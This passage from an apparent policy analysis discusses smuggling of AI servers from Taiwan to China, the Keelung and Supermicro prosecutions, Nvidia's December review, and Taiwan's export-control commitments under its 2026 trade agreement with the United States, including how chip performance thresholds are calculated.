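Two months before the Keelung searches, American prosecutors charged three other people linked to Supermicro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* named them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw, a US citizen, co-founded Supermicro and was a senior vice president there. Sun and Chang are citizens of Taiwan. Chang was a fugitive when the department announced the charges; he is not the Nvidia manager with the same surname.

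The department accuses the three of conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States to China. American law made the diversion itself a crime, so prosecutors could allege a breach of export controls directly. The Associated Press (2026) puts the servers' value at "billions of dollars", and 何 puts it at US$2.5 billion since 2024, about a hundred times the value of the 74 servers in the Keelung case.

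The gap between the two cases is one reason not to use the Keelung numbers to estimate the scale of diversion from Taiwan. If the court accepts them, they give a minimum, which rose during the investigation from more than ten servers in May to roughly 50 in July and 74 in August. Servers of this type usually hold eight AI chips, so 74 would contain about 600, while a large AI data centre uses many thousands of chips.

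The 56 intercepted servers were 43 percent of one order, and customs officers missed every earlier shipment in it, so the figure does not show what share of such shipments customs catches. Luck may also have played a part, since the case grew out of a drugs investigation, according to 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*. This need not conflict with the account of customs officers spotting irregularities, but it suggests that Taiwan was not finding such schemes through routine checks on server exports.

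Prosecutions reveal more about how servers reach China than about how many do. The Keelung indictment describes a buyer that passed Nvidia's screening, a data centre that could not have run the servers, and three routes to China. It does not show how many other buyers did the same without being caught. A much better estimate would come from auditing a random sample of servers sold for use in Taiwan, Japan or Indonesia to see how many were still where the buyer had promised to install them.

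### Nvidia's review and the ministry's statement in December 2026

On 4 December Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that it was re-evaluating some shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan to check that they complied with US rules. Stan reported that the same filing delayed the company's quarterly report and disclosed a board investigation into whether anyone had broken export control rules. The review extends the concern beyond the single order in the Keelung indictment, though it is not an admission that any shipment was illegal.

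The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments. Compal and Asus were among the companies named, and even orders Nvidia had already approved would need to be reviewed again, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. Both companies replied in stock exchange filings that their operations were normal and they followed export control rules. Nvidia may still have made the request, since a company could hold back some servers and still describe its operations as normal. Taiwan's main share index fell 5.1 percent on 7 December, the first trading day after Nvidia's filing.

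The Ministry of Economic Affairs responded on 6 December that it was "highly concerned" about AI servers reaching China through third countries. It said it was working with American authorities to investigate such shipments and helping Taiwanese prosecutors. It added that several cases were already under judicial investigation, but did not say how many, who was involved or whether the Keelung case was one of them.

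## Bringing Taiwan's rules closer to those of the United States

On 12 February 2026 Taiwan and the United States signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (ART), in which Taiwan promised to bring its export controls into line with American ones. The two governments have no diplomatic relations, so their unofficial missions, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), signed on their behalf. Most of the agreement concerns tariffs, product standards and purchases, but Article 5.2 contains the export control commitments. If Taiwan carries them out, prosecutors in a future case like Keelung's should have an export offence to charge.

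### What Taiwan promised

Under Article 5.2, Taiwan must:

- align with the American export controls in force, and ensure that nobody undermines them or supplies what they block
- issue new measures to stop the diversion of advanced semiconductors and related equipment, machine tools and advanced computing items to "covered nations", which US defence law defines as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran
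- align its rules with American ones, particularly the foreign direct product rule on semiconductors
- enforce its controls through both administrative and criminal action
- start legal reforms to allow catch-all controls for national security purposes beyond weapons of mass destruction, and to control intangible technology
- consult the United States regularly, with a view to restricting Taiwanese dealings with parties on the US Entity List and the US Treasury's sanctions lists

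The commitment on American lists is the weakest, because Taiwan must consult but need not copy any names. The commitment on catch-all controls, which cover goods that are not on any list, could change more. Taiwan's existing catch-all rule applies when an export might help someone make weapons. A wider rule could let the ministry stop a server bound for a Chinese surveillance agency without linking it to a weapons programme. Intangible technology, which includes know-how and files that never pass through customs, is a long-standing weak link in Taiwan's controls, according to *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* (2026) by Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University.

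The agreement does not define "align". Article 5.2 refers to American controls "in force", which suggests that Taiwan has to keep up as they change. The ban on undermining those controls suggests that Taiwan's rules could be stricter than the United States' but not looser. The article sets no deadlines, although the agreement gives Taiwan six months after it takes effect to accept American car standards and drug approvals.

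No tribunal would settle a dispute over these questions. A side that believes the other has broken the agreement may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". In practice, the United States would decide whether Taiwan had aligned closely enough with U.S. rules.

### What Taiwan received, and why the agreement is not in force

The United States agreed to cut its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 percent, charged on top of ordinary duties, to 15 percent with ordinary duties included. In return, Taiwan made concessions and Taiwanese companies pledged to invest at least $250 billion, as Yee notes.

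A separate memorandum from January 2026, which matters more for the chip industry, promises Taiwan preferential treatment if the United States puts national security tariffs on semiconductors. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says this treatment takes account of Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment". Chips and other information technology products make up more than 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026), a report of a Taiwanese cabinet briefing.

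In the same month that the two sides signed the ART, the US Supreme Court ruled that the reciprocal tariffs that were part of the bargain had no valid legal basis. Seeking to replace the tariffs, the Trump administration opened two investigations under Section 301 of the US Trade Act. The first, on goods made with forced labour, led to a 10 percent tariff on some Taiwanese products in July. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun warned at the time that the rate was not final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

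The second investigation concerns excess manufacturing capacity. On 25 November USTR proposed a 15 percent rate for Taiwan to replace the 10 percent. It also proposed an alternative of 25 percent on all Taiwanese goods, less existing Section 301 tariffs, if Taiwan's commitments do not satisfy it. USTR plans to begin hearings on 25 January 2027.

So in early December the tariff rate on goods covered by the July tariff was lower than it would be under the ART. Taiwan still had reason to want the agreement, because it hoped to secure a rate of 15 percent and avoid one of 25 percent. The agreement was not yet in force. According to *美車何時進口零關稅？* (謝, 2026), Cheng said on 26 November that the government would send it to the legislature once the American investigation had ended and confirmed the 15 percent rate. Opposition parties hold a majority in the legislature.

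The Ministry of Economic Affairs can control AI chips without waiting for that vote, because the Foreign Trade Act already lets it change the goods lists and restricted areas by notice.

### What alignment could mean in law

The ministry could add AI chips and servers to its dual-use list. Exporters would then need a permit for every destination unless an exemption applied. Those with recognised compliance programmes, for example, could still ship to the United States and Japan without one. A seller without an exemption who declared Japan as the destination would have to give the International Trade Administration evidence of the end use before shipping. This would help prevent diversion through third countries, but the agency could still be deceived by false documents, which the Keelung defendants allegedly used to get past Nvidia's and Supermicro's checks.

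**Controlling sales to every buyer in China.** To make unauthorised sales to China a crime, the ministry would also have to widen the entry for mainland China on its list of restricted areas. That entry omits integrated circuits and key materials for wafers, according to *立院公聽會討論修貿易法* (許, 2026), a report for Taiwan's Public Television Service.

Hong Kong could remain a gap in Taiwan's rules. Unless Taiwan treated the territory as part of China, as the United States does, an exporter could declare a buyer there and face only administrative penalties.

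If Taiwan adopted every name on the US Entity List, its exporters would need permits to sell those parties anything, including goods that contain no American technology. This would cover known companies and their listed subsidiaries, but it would do little to stop a new intermediary such as Flying Tiger, which had got onto Nvidia's own list of approved customers. Reviewing older American listings, as a Taiwanese researcher proposed in August, would bring some of the same benefit while leaving the decisions to Taiwan's government.

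**Reaching goods made abroad.** Taiwan's permits apply when goods leave or pass through Taiwan, but its manufacturers also assemble servers in Mexico and Southeast Asia. A Taiwanese version of the US foreign direct product rule could require a permit when a factory in Malaysia ships a server built around a chip made in Taiwan. This would be the largest legal change of the four and the hardest to enforce, because Taiwan has no customs officers in Malaysia. It could, however, punish a Taiwanese parent company.

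*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to align local regulations with the American rule. That could mean a Taiwanese rule for foreign factories or, more modestly, a Taiwanese permit requirement for goods leaving Taiwan that the American rule already covers. The more modest reading fits better with the ministry's stated worry that Taiwan could become a transshipment loophole. That requirement would overlap heavily with a new entry on the goods list.

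Taiwan could close most of the gap that the Keelung case exposed by both listing the goods and widening the China entry, without copying the whole American system.

### How a performance threshold works

A control on "AI chips" needs a test that separates them from the chips in phones and cars. Bloomberg reported in June that Taiwan's plan would cover AI chips above a certain level of computing power, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制* (2026). The United States already uses such a test, which it calls total processing performance (TPP):

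TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can theoretically perform each second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the work in running an AI model. The formula doubles the figure because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits used for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing the score just by quoting the speed for a different format. If the formats still give different scores, the highest one counts.

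Nvidia's specifications for its HGX B300 system, which holds eight B300 chips, give 72 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) for 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes that the chips can skip some zeros in the data. The American test does not allow this shortcut, which doubles the speed, so the relevant figure is 36 petaflops, or 4,500 trillion operations a second for each chip. Nvidia already counts multiplications and additions separately, so there is no need to double again:

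4,500 × 8 = 36,000

The B300 does better still with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia gives about 108 petaflops for the eight chips without the shortcut, or 13,500 trillion operations a second each:

13,500 × 4 = 54,000

The main American threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in October 2023. The B300's TPP is about eleven times that. A second test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine. It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A server that contains a controlled chip is also controlled.

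BIS uses a further pair of limits to decide which applications from China it will consider. Since January 2026 it has reviewed them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter meets other conditions. The same formula gives these results for three Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | American treatment of sales to China |
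|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | Below the main threshold, but BIS has required a licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licence required; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| B300 | 54,000 | Licence required; too powerful for the January 2026 policy |

Any threshold Taiwan is likely to choose would cover the B300. The harder choice is how to treat chips like the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the American limits. BIS controlled the H20 through a letter to Nvidia about the chip's memory and connection speeds, so a Taiwanese rule that copied only the 4,800 threshold would not cover it.

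Taiwan would also need a policy on which permits to grant, because two governments with identical thresholds for requiring a permit can still decide the same application differently.

### From the June reports to the October confirmation

The plan became public in June 2026, a few weeks after the first detentions in the Keelung case. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said officials were considering restricting sales to all customers in China, which risked a rebuke from Beijing. Newtalk's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴？* (2026) reported the ministry's reply that Taiwan and the United States were in talks on controls for high-end chips.

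On 17 June the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told legislators that his ministry had begun revising the relevant laws and would act as soon as it could. It first needed agreement from other bodies, including the finance ministry and the National Science and Technology Council, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026).

Kung was more definite in October, telling Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced semiconductors to its controlled goods. Anyone who then illegally sent them to China would face criminal charges under the Foreign Trade Act and up to five years in prison. Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (2026) noted that he did not say when the measure would take effect.

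Legislators from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party proposed their own amendment to the Foreign Trade Act to tighten controls on chip exports to China. 台灣大紀元's *晶片輸陸 經濟部研議加強管制* reported that the legislature's economics committee held a hearing on the bill on 2 November. The ministry could list chips without the bill, but it may need new legislation to meet other ART commitments, such as controls on intangible technology.

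In early December the ministry was still studying the measures and discussing them with companies, Stan reported. It had not announced a start date. It also had not decided on the performance threshold, how to treat Hong Kong, or whether exporters would need permits for every destination or only for China.

### Trust, cost and retaliation

The Keelung case is the best argument for the change, because prosecutors had no export offence to charge and relied on breach of trust and forgery instead.

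Lin argues more broadly that Taiwan's cooperation on chips has depended too heavily on one company, TSMC, complying with American rules, and that the ART begins to replace this with an agreement between governments. The Sophgo affair supports this argument, since TSMC's compliance did not keep its chips away from Huawei. A government agency might not have spotted the deception either, but it could at least share intelligence with its American counterpart.

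Taiwan could also gain some goodwill. Under Article 5.4 the United States "may" take Taiwan's cooperation into account when it administers US export controls, and will consider it when deciding on tariff exceptions. Neither clause guarantees Taiwan better treatment. Still, a 25 percent tariff has been proposed as the alternative, so visibly failing to act against smuggling could be expensive for Taiwan.

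Taiwanese leaders have been uneasy about restricting an industry that has given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). But the industry would lose little lawful business from a control limited to China, because sellers of these chips already need an American licence. It would lose more if permits were required for all destinations. 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026) reported that the server maker Gigabyte had paused some orders to Southeast Asia, which accounts for 20 to 25 percent of its server business, while it waited for export permits. A second application in Taipei could add to such delays, unless the agency accepted an American licence as evidence of the end use.

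Beijing's response is harder to predict. China has gained more legal tools since July 2025, when it barred dual-use exports to eight Taiwanese organisations. Wu Chia-hsun, an economist at Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, pointed to Chinese rules from April 2026 that provide for retaliation against foreign sanctions. Wu warned that Taiwanese engineers based in cities such as Shanghai could face a greater risk of law enforcement action and exit bans.

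China also has reasons for restraint. Chips and parts for information technology products make up more than 80 percent of what Taiwan sells to China, and Chinese factories need them. Punishing selected companies or individuals would probably hurt China less than interrupting that trade.

### The South Africa episode

Taiwan has seldom used its chips to pressure another country. It tried in 2025, after South Africa downgraded Taiwan's representative office and pressed it to leave Pretoria, the seat of government. In September Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 products, including chips, to South Africa. The rule was due to start after a 60-day notice period, but Taiwan suspended it two days after the announcement, saying that South Africa had offered to talk.

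The threat may have helped bring about that offer, but Taiwan dropped the measure before it stopped any shipments, and South Africa is a minor customer with little power to retaliate. A government this cautious is unlikely to use a control on AI chips to bargain with Beijing. It can more easily defend a standing rule based on computing power, which it shares with the United States and can present as a security measure.

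### Following a policy that keeps changing

American policy has changed direction several times since early 2025. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for H20 sales to China. In May it announced it would rescind a Biden-era rule that would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world, and in July it said it would grant the H20 licences. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, and BIS adopted its case-by-case policy the next month. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again by extending its licence requirement to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries.

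If Taiwan had copied each step, its exporters would have had to adjust to two sets of changes instead of one. Taiwan would also have had to defend the relaxations. The H200 decision would have been especially awkward because Taiwanese officials could have been asked to approve sales of advanced chips to China soon after promising Washington to keep such chips out. Under the American scheme, the chips go to the United States for testing before they go to China, so officials might have avoided the question on the technicality that Taiwan's own export was to the United States.

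Taiwan can limit its exposure to changes in American policy by keeping the list of controlled goods fixed and giving officials discretion over permits. If Washington loosened its policy, Taiwan could approve more applications without rewriting its law, or keep refusing them if it thought the change unwise. Refusal would strain relations with Washington, since Taiwan would be blocking sales that an American president had approved for an American company.

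Taiwan may face the added difficulty of settling its own rules while the United States and China are still bargaining over American ones, because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
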